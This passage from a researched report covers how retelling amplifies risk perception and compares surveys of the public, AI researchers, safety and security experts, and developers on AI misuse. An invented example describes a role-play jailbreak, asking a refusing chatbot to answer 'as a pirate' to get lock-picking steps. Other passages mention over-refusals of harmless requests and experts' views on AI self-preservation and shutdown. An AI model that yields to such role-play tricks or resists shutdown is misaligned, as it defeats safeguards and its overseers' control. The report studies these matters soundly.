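Historical cases can't show whether retelling changed people's minds, because so much else was happening at the same time. To isolate the effect, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, had people pass information along 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. Only the first person in each chain saw the source material, spending 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. That person discussed triclosan with a second participant, who then discussed it with a third, and so on.

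Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen made it into the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People added seven new pieces, of which two survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth position. By then, people in different chains were talking about subjects as varied as breastfeeding and Greenpeace protests.

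Warnings survived better than reassurances. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remained at the tenth position. A message that started with equal numbers of each would therefore end up about 69% negative, even though it would contain fewer warnings than at the start and none of them would have become stronger.

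Participants also edited the message to suit their own opinions. Those who thought triclosan was more dangerous tended to drop reassurances and keep warnings, though the correlation was only 0.25. The balance of the message they heard had a clearer effect on them. Moussaïd and colleagues describe it with a simple equation, in which an opinion runs from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous) and the message is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative:

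new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (message − old opinion)

Here *s* is the strength of social influence, which the researchers estimated at 0.45. Someone whose old opinion is 0.30 and who hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.53. The estimate is rough because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan beforehand, so the researchers had to use participants' views on chemicals in food and cosmetics as their "old opinion".

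They then used the equation to simulate longer chains. When everyone in a simulated chain started with the same bias, even a neutral message gradually changed to match it. After enough retellings, a message that first contradicted the group's opinion could end up reinforcing it. This result is probably the most relevant to online forums, where like-minded people talk mainly to one another, but it comes from the simulations. The people in the real chains had a wide range of opinions.

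Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether going back to the original facts corrects the distortion caused by retelling. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also read the original documents.

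The messages about nuclear energy became more negative as participants retold them. The messages about food additives, which participants dreaded less, showed no clear trend. Of all the positive or negative statements across every position in the retelling chain, 74% were negative for nuclear energy, compared with 65% for food additives.

Rereading the documents made the messages more accurate but not clearly less alarming. Among the sixth participants in the chains, those who had reread the documents distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who hadn't, and added much more new information. In the nuclear chains, however, their messages were still more negative than those of the first participants, who had read the same documents. Jagiello and Hills conclude that giving people the facts again did not correct the bias. That may be too strong, because the key comparison was between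 seven people who had reread the documents and seven who hadn't, a sample so small that it could easily miss a moderate improvement. The experiment does show that someone can get the facts right again and still pass on mostly the frightening ones.

Participants who said they knew more about the subject changed their opinions less after reading a negative message. Hazard specialists might therefore be harder to alarm with a dramatic story about their own field.

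Retelling doesn't always increase alarm in laboratory studies. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, studied one step in a chain of retellings about triclosan with 146 participants. Half of them were first put under stress by having to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Their concern rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale after they read articles about triclosan, compared with 23 points in the control group, and they passed on a smaller proportion of negative statements. Even in the control group, one retelling barely changed the balance. Of the statements that took a side, about 80% were negative in the articles and about 77% in the control group's messages.

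In a different kind of experiment, *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their network neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false and the warnings were true. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals also spread further than true warnings in the first round when a disaster was coming, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. People who have never experienced a disaster may be quicker to pass on good news, and no one has yet experienced catastrophic chatbot misuse.

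### One screenshot, two audiences

Retelling could push the public's and technical users' views of a risk in opposite directions, as in this invented example. A user asks a chatbot how to pick a cheap padlock, and it refuses. The user asks again, telling it to answer as a pirate, and it explains, so the user posts a screenshot of the jailbreak. The information is in any hobbyist's guide to locks, and nobody breaks into anything.

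A newspaper and a programmers' forum both pick up the story:

| | Newspaper | Programmers' forum |
|---|---|---|
| Detail that survives | A chatbot explained a burglar's technique | The "dangerous" secret was about a cheap padlock |
| Detail that disappears | Anyone could already find the instructions | A silly change of wording defeated a safeguard |
| Signal value | The company can't control its product | The company is protecting people from nothing |
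| Likely response | Calls for stricter rules | Jokes, and more pirates |

Every sentence in both accounts could be accurate. The newspaper makes the risk seem larger to its readers by leaving out how little the answer added, and the forum makes it seem smaller to programmers by leaving out how easily the safeguard failed. Neither account addresses whether the trick also works on requests for help with a dangerous virus, or whether the answers would be useful, which matters most for catastrophic misuse. The screenshot contains no evidence about that, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger very much.

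Moussaïd and colleagues' equation illustrates how the two retellings could push people apart. Suppose a newspaper reader starts at 0.60 and reads the article, which is 90% negative, while a programmer starts at 0.30 and reads the forum thread, which is 10% negative. With *s* at 0.45, the newspaper reader moves up to about 0.74 and the programmer down to 0.21, so the gap between them grows from 0.30 to about 0.53. If both had read the same account, whatever its slant, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.17. In this model, a shared message that influences two people equally always brings them closer together, so they move apart only if they hear different versions.

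People increasingly hear different versions of the same risk story. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues note that social media algorithms promote material that fits a user's preferences. They also cite research by Hopfer and colleagues showing that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another. Some users join in for approval, and a good joke about a padlock wins it on a forum whether or not the joke is fair to the company.

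These ripple effects could then drive the two groups further apart. The company, embarrassed by the article, trains its chatbot to refuse more questions about locks. A locksmith gets a refusal and posts it on the forum, where it looks like proof that the safeguards are absurd. More users try to defeat them, and the newspaper reports their successes as proof that the safeguards are weak. The real danger could rise or fall. Engineers who spend the week on lock questions have less time to work on questions about pathogens, but the publicity might also lead them to discover that the pirate trick works on much more dangerous requests and to fix the weakness.

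Real audiences vary more than this. A computer-security engineer on the forum might ignore the padlock and focus only on the failed safeguard, and a newspaper might treat the incident as a joke.

AI researchers have borrowed the framework's vocabulary more than they have tested its claims. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They used language models to help sort the posts into themes and grouped some under "Social Influence and Risk Amplification". This group made up about a fifth of the posts in their breakdown and covered job losses, misinformation and how the communities were run. Some users went from worrying about fake video to predicting that no evidence would be believable. But Zhu and colleagues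 did not follow a story from one audience to another, and people who join a forum about AI dangers are likely to be worried already. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people talk about AI in general is still relatively scarce.

### Does the framework explain anything?

Critics object that the framework classifies reactions well after the fact but does not predict them well. A researcher can say that the stations amplified the risk if concern rises after an event, or attenuated it if concern falls. The padlock example has this weakness, because it could just as easily have been written with the newspaper making light of the risk and the programmers panicking.

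Kasperson and colleagues reply in the 2022 review that they proposed a framework, not a theory, and that a framework can help organise evidence and suggest hypotheses. This defence is reasonable, but it is less ambitious than their original aim. In 1988 they hoped that a full theory would eventually explain why particular risks are amplified more or less, and they left open whether it could predict public reactions. In the 2022 review, they still list why and how some risks are amplified as an open question.

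*Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification appears to be systematically related to characteristics of the risks and events. The chain experiments also tested predictions that could have failed, and some did. For example, messages about food additives showed no clear drift. The successes support specific hypotheses about retelling, but not the framework as a whole, which would have been consistent with either result.

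The critics Rayner and Rip complained that the word "amplification" implies a correct level of risk, known to experts, which the public then distorts. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the amplifier is meant to enlarge the media coverage or the risk itself. Even the coverage is hard to interpret, because a message that reaches more people doesn't necessarily make them more afraid. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European report on food safety, cites this as a reason for caution about social media.

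In their original article, Kasperson and colleagues rejected the distinction between a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. They argued that Three Mile Island had real social and economic consequences that a count of deaths would miss, so a strong public reaction could correct a narrow technical estimate. Yet the same article describes attenuation as leading to "underestimation", which makes sense only if there is a true risk to underestimate. Later researchers, including Busby and Duckett, have tried to avoid the problem by studying how groups explain one another's reactions to a risk without declaring any group right.

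The objection matters more for catastrophic chatbot misuse than for radon or smoking, where researchers can count illnesses and deaths. Someone who says the media have amplified the danger of such misuse, or that programmers have attenuated it, is assuming an answer to the disputed question of how large the danger is. Researchers can still measure amplification as the chain experiments do, by comparing a retelling with its source, such as a test report or screenshot. That comparison can show that a newspaper dropped the reassuring half of a report, even if nobody knows whether the report was too alarming or too calm.

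## Surveys comparing the public with AI researchers

Several teams have surveyed the general public and AI researchers, most of whom do not study safety. The two groups differ widely in what they expect to gain from AI but much less in their views on its misuse. However, most of the questions were about "AI" in general, and no team asked about a chatbot helping someone cause a catastrophe.

### Who expects to benefit

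The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024, using a panel it recruits by randomly selecting home addresses. Between 14 August and 31 October, it also surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts from among the authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of the experts have probably never built a model.

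Pew asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected a positive effect. The groups were even further apart about their own lives. 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public.

Rowe and Wright's warning about older studies applies here, because a gap between experts and laypeople may come from the experts' demographics rather than their knowledge. Pew's figures allow a rough check of whether sex explains the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The experts' overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's. Differences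 in income or education might explain more of the gap.

A larger survey found the same optimism among researchers in other countries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses to a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They copied some questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Among the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of the researchers shared.

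Americans have since come to use chatbots much more, but they have not become optimistic about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive one. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought too slowly.

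Adults under 30 used AI more than older people did, but they were also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. This suggests that regular use alone doesn't make people comfortable with AI. Pew didn't survey experts this time, so it is unclear from these figures whether the gap between experts and the public has grown since 2024.

### Where the groups agree

The experts in Pew's 2024 survey were calmer than the public about some harms but not others. These are the percentages of each group who were extremely or very concerned:

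| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |

The item on inaccurate information covers ordinary chatbot errors as well as deliberate deception, so the near-agreement on it does not show that experts and the public agree about misuse. Pew Research Center found that two concerns closer to misuse, AI impersonating people and the misuse of personal data, were common in both groups.

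O'Donovan and colleagues included more explicit examples of misuse in their survey. They gave researchers the British survey's list of possible negative impacts and asked them to select the ones they thought AI could have. The researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. Groups that rank harms in the same order can still differ in how worried they are, but the researchers clearly saw crime as a risk too.

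The most direct comparison comes from Germany. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted the psychometric method to AI and surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

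| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Risk (experts) | Risk (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 | −19 | 5 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

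Both groups gave misuse by criminals the highest risk rating of all 71 statements and the most negative overall rating. The experts also rated it the most likely. They considered most developments less risky than the public did, but this one slightly riskier. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the ten-point difference in risk could be due to chance. The difference in likelihood is more than twice as large, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

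Some respondents seem to have factored likelihood into their ratings of "risk". The experts gave the destruction of humanity a personal risk of 31, but gave AI "independently" writing news a 70. Since they can't have thought a news article would harm them more than extinction, they probably scored extinction low because they thought it was very unlikely, and AI-written news high because they considered it almost certain. Misuse by criminals may have ranked highest partly because everyone could be confident that some of it would happen.

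The statement also doesn't specify the crime. A participant who pictured a fake phone call from a bank and one who pictured a cyberattack on a hospital could have given the same rating. The survey therefore shows that AI researchers take criminal misuse seriously, but not which crimes they had in mind.

### What researchers say when they choose the words

An open question avoids putting ideas into people's heads. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. They read the answers and assigned each to as many as three categories. No single worry dominated:

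| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

Their "malicious use" category is the closest match to misuse in the sense of deliberately harming others. Their "misuse" category mostly covers people using AI incompetently, but the two are hard to separate. The example they give of a misuse answer describes a powerful tool that people could misuse "in the wrong hands", which sounds at least as much like malice as incompetence. Their example of malicious use mentions armed forces, profit-hungry corporations and other bad actors.

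Karanam, the survey's main coder, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many researchers worried about misuse but few described a specific case. About 390 answers mentioned malicious use, but nobody knows how many of those researchers had a pathogen in mind and how many a fake video. The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare surveys of the public, and experts are apparently no more precise when they choose their own words.

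The low figure for existential risk is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, and O'Donovan and colleagues treat it as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But the question allowed only one main worry, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers considered extinction a serious possibility. Someone who put the chance at 5% might still have answered "fraud", because fraud is already happening. Likewise, 10.6% chose malicious use as their main worry, but the rest may have worried about it too.

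A small American poll suggests that the public has similar priorities. For *What concerns people about AI?*, an article on the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 people in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, from low-quality AI content to weaponised drones. They were most concerned about misinformation, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. All three usually involve someone using AI against other people. The list did not include biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical systems, so the poll can't show where the public would have ranked catastrophic misuse.

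People in this poll who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others too, and a single common factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. An answer about scams may therefore partly reflect a general feeling about AI. In the other surveys, researchers were much more positive about AI than the public but not much calmer about criminals using it, so they seem to have had more specific reasons for worrying about misuse.

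Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict how concerned they were. This is weak evidence about technical users, because only ten participants called themselves experts and some people who say they know a lot about AI may never have written code.

### High risk and high benefit

How can researchers see so much danger in criminal use and still be so positive about AI? One possibility is that they give risk less weight when they form an overall opinion. Brauner and colleagues tested this with a regression, a statistical method that here estimates how a person's overall rating of AI changes with the risk and benefit they see in it. They averaged each participant's ratings across the statements. With −100 to +100 rescaled to run from −1 to +1, the results were roughly:

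experts: overall rating = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: overall rating = −0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

(The public's equation also has a starting value, but it was too close to zero to distinguish from it.)

Suppose two people see the same benefit in AI, but one rates its risk 20 points higher. The equations predict that the more worried person's overall rating will be about 4 points lower if both are experts and about 7 points lower if both are members of the public. Both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, about three times as much among experts and twice as much among the public.

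Experts who see more risk in AI than other experts do are only slightly more negative about AI as a whole, but experts as a group mark down risky developments about as heavily as the public does. Brauner and colleagues also ran the analysis on the average ratings of the 71 statements, to see whether riskier statements got worse overall ratings. The weights on risk were almost identical, at 0.48 for the experts and 0.50 for the public.

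Members of the public who saw more benefit in AI usually saw less risk. The correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Older research has found this inverse link inconsistently. It may be weaker among experts because people who work on AI find it easier to judge its usefulness and its danger separately, while others may form one general opinion of it.

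A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with the public, and used a statistical method to group people with similar views of risk and benefit:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
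| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists thought AI was both very risky and very beneficial. If "positive" means seeing high benefits and low risks, and "sceptical" means the reverse, as the labels suggest, then 62% of the scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits. The shares who saw high risks would be much closer, at 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public.

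### Which answers the public would forbid

The surveys above cover AI in general, but chatbots refuse particular requests. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 adult US citizens between 1 and 5 April 2026 whether AI tools that anyone can use should be allowed to do specific things. Each person saw 10 of 15 items, chosen at random, so roughly 700 people answered each one.

| Item | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed | Don't know |
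|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% | 8% |
| Instructions for or encouragement of self-harm | 4% | 86% | 9% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 5% | 85% | 8% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% | 13% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% | 17% |
| Advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% | 25% |

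The public is very far from sharing the opinion, common among technical users arguing online, that refusing to provide a drug recipe is absurd. But online forums are a poor guide to what programmers think, because those who don't mind a refusal have little reason to post about it. Even an opinion held by only four per cent of adult US citizens would have roughly ten million supporters, easily enough to fill every forum on the subject.

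In the same YouGov survey, 11% of respondents said they had used AI to help with coding. Even if everyone who would allow AI tools to provide drug instructions were in this group, they would make up only about a third of it. The rest would have opposed this, said they didn't know or preferred not to say. Professional programmers are a much smaller group, however, and all of them could disagree with the public without much effect on the national figures.

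YouGov found that the share of people who would forbid instructions was ten points higher for drugs than for weapons. If people were judging by how many deaths an answer could contribute to, they would probably have been stricter about weapons. About half of the gap comes from people who were unsure about weapons, and YouGov did not specify whether "weapons" meant a hunting knife or a nerve agent. Among college graduates, 87% would forbid instructions for weapons, compared with 71% of people without a degree, while the two groups barely differed about drugs. Graduates may have imagined more dangerous weapons, but YouGov did not ask respondents what they had in mind.

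People can support a rule without fearing the harm it is supposed to prevent. Someone might want chatbots to refuse drug recipes because the drugs are illegal, or because a company shouldn't profit from providing them, without expecting a refusal to save any lives. More than half of the public would forbid even medical information that stops short of a diagnosis, though hardly anyone considers such information a weapon. Respondents also didn't have to accept any drawbacks of the rules they supported. The question did not mention over-refusals, and 31% of respondents said they never used AI tools, so many had probably never had one refuse a harmless request.

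Researchers can worry about a harm and still oppose a rule against it. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, malicious use was the researchers' most common worry, yet most of them wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey did not define "open source", but the term usually means that anyone can download and alter a model, which allows users to train it to stop refusing requests. Some of these researchers may consider control by a few companies more dangerous than misuse, or may think determined attackers would obtain a model anyway. A survey that measured only support for restrictions would have missed their worry about misuse.

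### How far to trust the comparison

Few of the invited researchers took part. About 7.6% of the authors on O'Donovan and colleagues' mailing list started the survey, and the final analysis included only about 4%. Bao and colleagues had a response rate of 8%. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, partly through their own professional networks, and kept 119. Pew could not weight its experts' answers to match the whole field because nobody has reliable figures on who works in it.

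This is a bigger problem for the agreement on harms than for the gap on benefits. Suppose that only 17% of all AI experts were optimistic about AI's effect on the US, the same share as in the general public. For 56% of Pew's sample to be optimistic, optimists would have to have been about six times as likely as other experts to take part, which seems implausible. But if experts who were highly concerned about inaccurate information were just twice as likely as others to respond, the 70% in the sample would correspond to only 54% of all experts, which is 12 points below the public instead of 4 points above.

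The samples of the public have weaknesses too. YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in online panel and weights them to resemble the country, but they may still be more comfortable with technology than average. Brauner and colleagues also used a commercial panel and paid each participant about one euro. Pew's random recruitment is better, although people can still decline to join.

Some of the comparisons also span different countries and years. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from 92 countries, surveyed in 2024, with the British public, surveyed in 2023. They found no substantial differences on major issues between UK-based researchers and the rest, but this doesn't account for the year between the surveys, when chatbots were improving quickly. Brauner and colleagues surveyed experts in English and the public in German, so a small difference in a rating could come from the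 translation.

The age of the data is a more serious problem. Pew, O'Donovan and colleagues, and Brauner and colleagues had all finished surveying researchers by the end of 2024, before models reached expert level on the biology and cybersecurity tests that matter most for catastrophic misuse. Researchers who follow those tests may have become more worried since, and their 2024 answers would not reflect that. Pew and YouGov ran surveys in 2026, but only of the public.

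Averages for AI researchers also hide differences by employer. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. More than three-quarters of their sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the researchers whose views seem so close to the public's in these surveys are mostly not those who build and sell chatbots.

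## Surveys of safety researchers, security specialists and developers

The surveys that compare AI researchers with the public mostly leave safety researchers mixed in with everyone else who works on AI. Field separated them in the survey of 111 AI experts. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the average ratings for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
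|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

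The safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other experts didn't clearly accept it, as their averages were only a little above 3, the neutral point. They also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and people in industry disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time. The experts differed much more on how large the danger is than on whether anyone should work on it.

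Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and probably only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 to the first statement, the average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14.

Even so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the safety researchers' answers varied about as much as everyone else's, the 1.7 points between them and the academics would be about three and a half times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. A bigger problem is that most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, Cambridge ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. Its members have probably read many of the same papers and discussed them with one another, so safety researchers elsewhere might be less unanimous.

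### Tools, agents and short texts

Field found that experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people could switch them off, that the risks were overstated, and that developers should build very advanced AI sooner. Experts who expected such systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation, were more likely to want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes these views as two distinct worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". But the same correlations would appear if most experts were somewhere in the middle, with only a few at each end.

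The tool view is much less reassuring about misuse than about AI escaping human control, because a tool's user can have harmful goals even if the tool has none. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically rather than an evil AI destroying humanity. Someone with this view could think the catastrophes safety researchers usually discuss are overstated and still worry about a chatbot helping a terrorist. Since Field's statements were about advanced AI in general, the gap over misuse could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

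The experts who knew more about safety research were somewhat more worried. Field asked how familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of this small correlation may come from the safety researchers, who know the term and are worried.

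The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this concept fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Some experts may also have read about the subject because they were already worried.

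Field's reading test could in principle distinguish between these, because it assigned the texts at random. Each expert read one of four short texts and rated the nine statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older essay by Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, intended as a baseline, was a *Wired* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

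This result is weak evidence about whether knowledge changes minds. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and spending a few minutes with an essay is very different from working in the field for a year. The baseline article was also the only one mainly about misuse, so the test had no neutral text for comparison. One unmoved reader objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence. People with those objections would need a different kind of evidence, and more essays of the same kind would probably irritate them.

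### Specialists in risk and security

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group of specialists, 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see after each round how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. Experts needed at least two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial publications on it. The group therefore includes policy advisers and ethicists as well as safety researchers.

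Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over the next five years:

| Risk | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

People who specialise in AI risk do not all rank misuse first. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have been in the top three of 12.5% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with about twice that share, but almost three-quarters of the experts left this risk out of their top three. Malicious use was also the most common worry in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of 4,260 AI researchers, but far fewer than half of them shared it.

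The experts also estimated severity, but only for risks on which they claimed expertise. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030 at 21% on average, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. A "catastrophe" could mean over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. The risk category was just as broad, covering both a state's autonomous weapons and one person's misuse of a tool that anyone can buy.

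These percentages are probably more useful for ranking the risks than as forecasts. Even with precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content. They had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and many people would put a few points on every level. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Nine of the participants worked at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

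Security specialists rank misuse higher. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), published in September by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports the institute's survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and other national security experts. Of these respondents, who were surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 72% ranked adversarial misuse of AI, such as creating biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to US national security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported and partnered in the survey.

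The 72% is not directly comparable with the Delphi study's 26.8%. The security specialists were ranking threats to one country's security, and people whose careers focus on adversaries tend to think of them first. "Adversarial misuse" also includes a hostile government's possible use of its own AI, which no chatbot's refusals could prevent.

The survey's hazard specialists gave more informative answers, though there were only 25 of them. Among these experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 64% were very or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to use biological research to cause harm, compared with 41% for chemistry. A third thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years, and only 12% thought it was unlikely ever to do so.

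The experts disagreed about what the danger is. Some were alarmed that AI can design new pathogens. Others replied that an attacker would still have to produce and spread the pathogen, and that most would fail at those steps. They also disagreed about whether the main threat comes from small groups or from states that can make weapons on a large scale. A chatbot's refusals matter much more if the threat is a small group with no laboratory experience.

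Like many AI researchers, the survey's 42 cybersecurity experts saw both large benefits and large dangers in AI. Of the experts, 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, but 57% thought it would shift the balance towards attackers in the near term. They worried mostly about the speed and number of attacks, and about less skilled people being able to carry them out, rather than entirely new kinds of attack.

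Some respondents doubted that officials could judge any of this for themselves. They said policymakers depend on AI companies for information and are badly placed to tell hype from technical fact. A biologist who has never tested a model may depend on the same companies, so agreement between hazard specialists and AI companies isn't always independent confirmation.

### What developers worry about

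The best evidence on whether developers take misuse seriously is a study of people who build software on AI models trained by others. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

In the interviews, Gao and colleagues deliberately left "AI safety" undefined and asked what concerned the developers. Thirteen of the 18 brought up harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and only five mentioned malicious use. But in the survey, which listed malicious use, 87% of respondents rated it very or extremely important. Developers may not think of misuse first, even if they consider it important when asked.

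The 87% figure may overstate how much the developers care, because they can call a safety problem important without doing anything about it. They rated all eight concerns highly, with averages from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5, and malicious use tied for fourth at 4.35. Their accounts of their own work suggest they give misuse a slightly lower priority. On a four-point scale of how much they did each activity, safety testing averaged 3.22 for the model's behaviour and 2.94 for misuse.

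Malicious use accounted for 27.7% of the incident reports, and almost the same share of interviewees, 28%, mentioned it. It is hard to establish from these figures that developers give misuse too little attention, as Gao and colleagues conclude. The first figure counts events that somebody chose to report, the second counts people, and neither shows how much attention misuse deserves.

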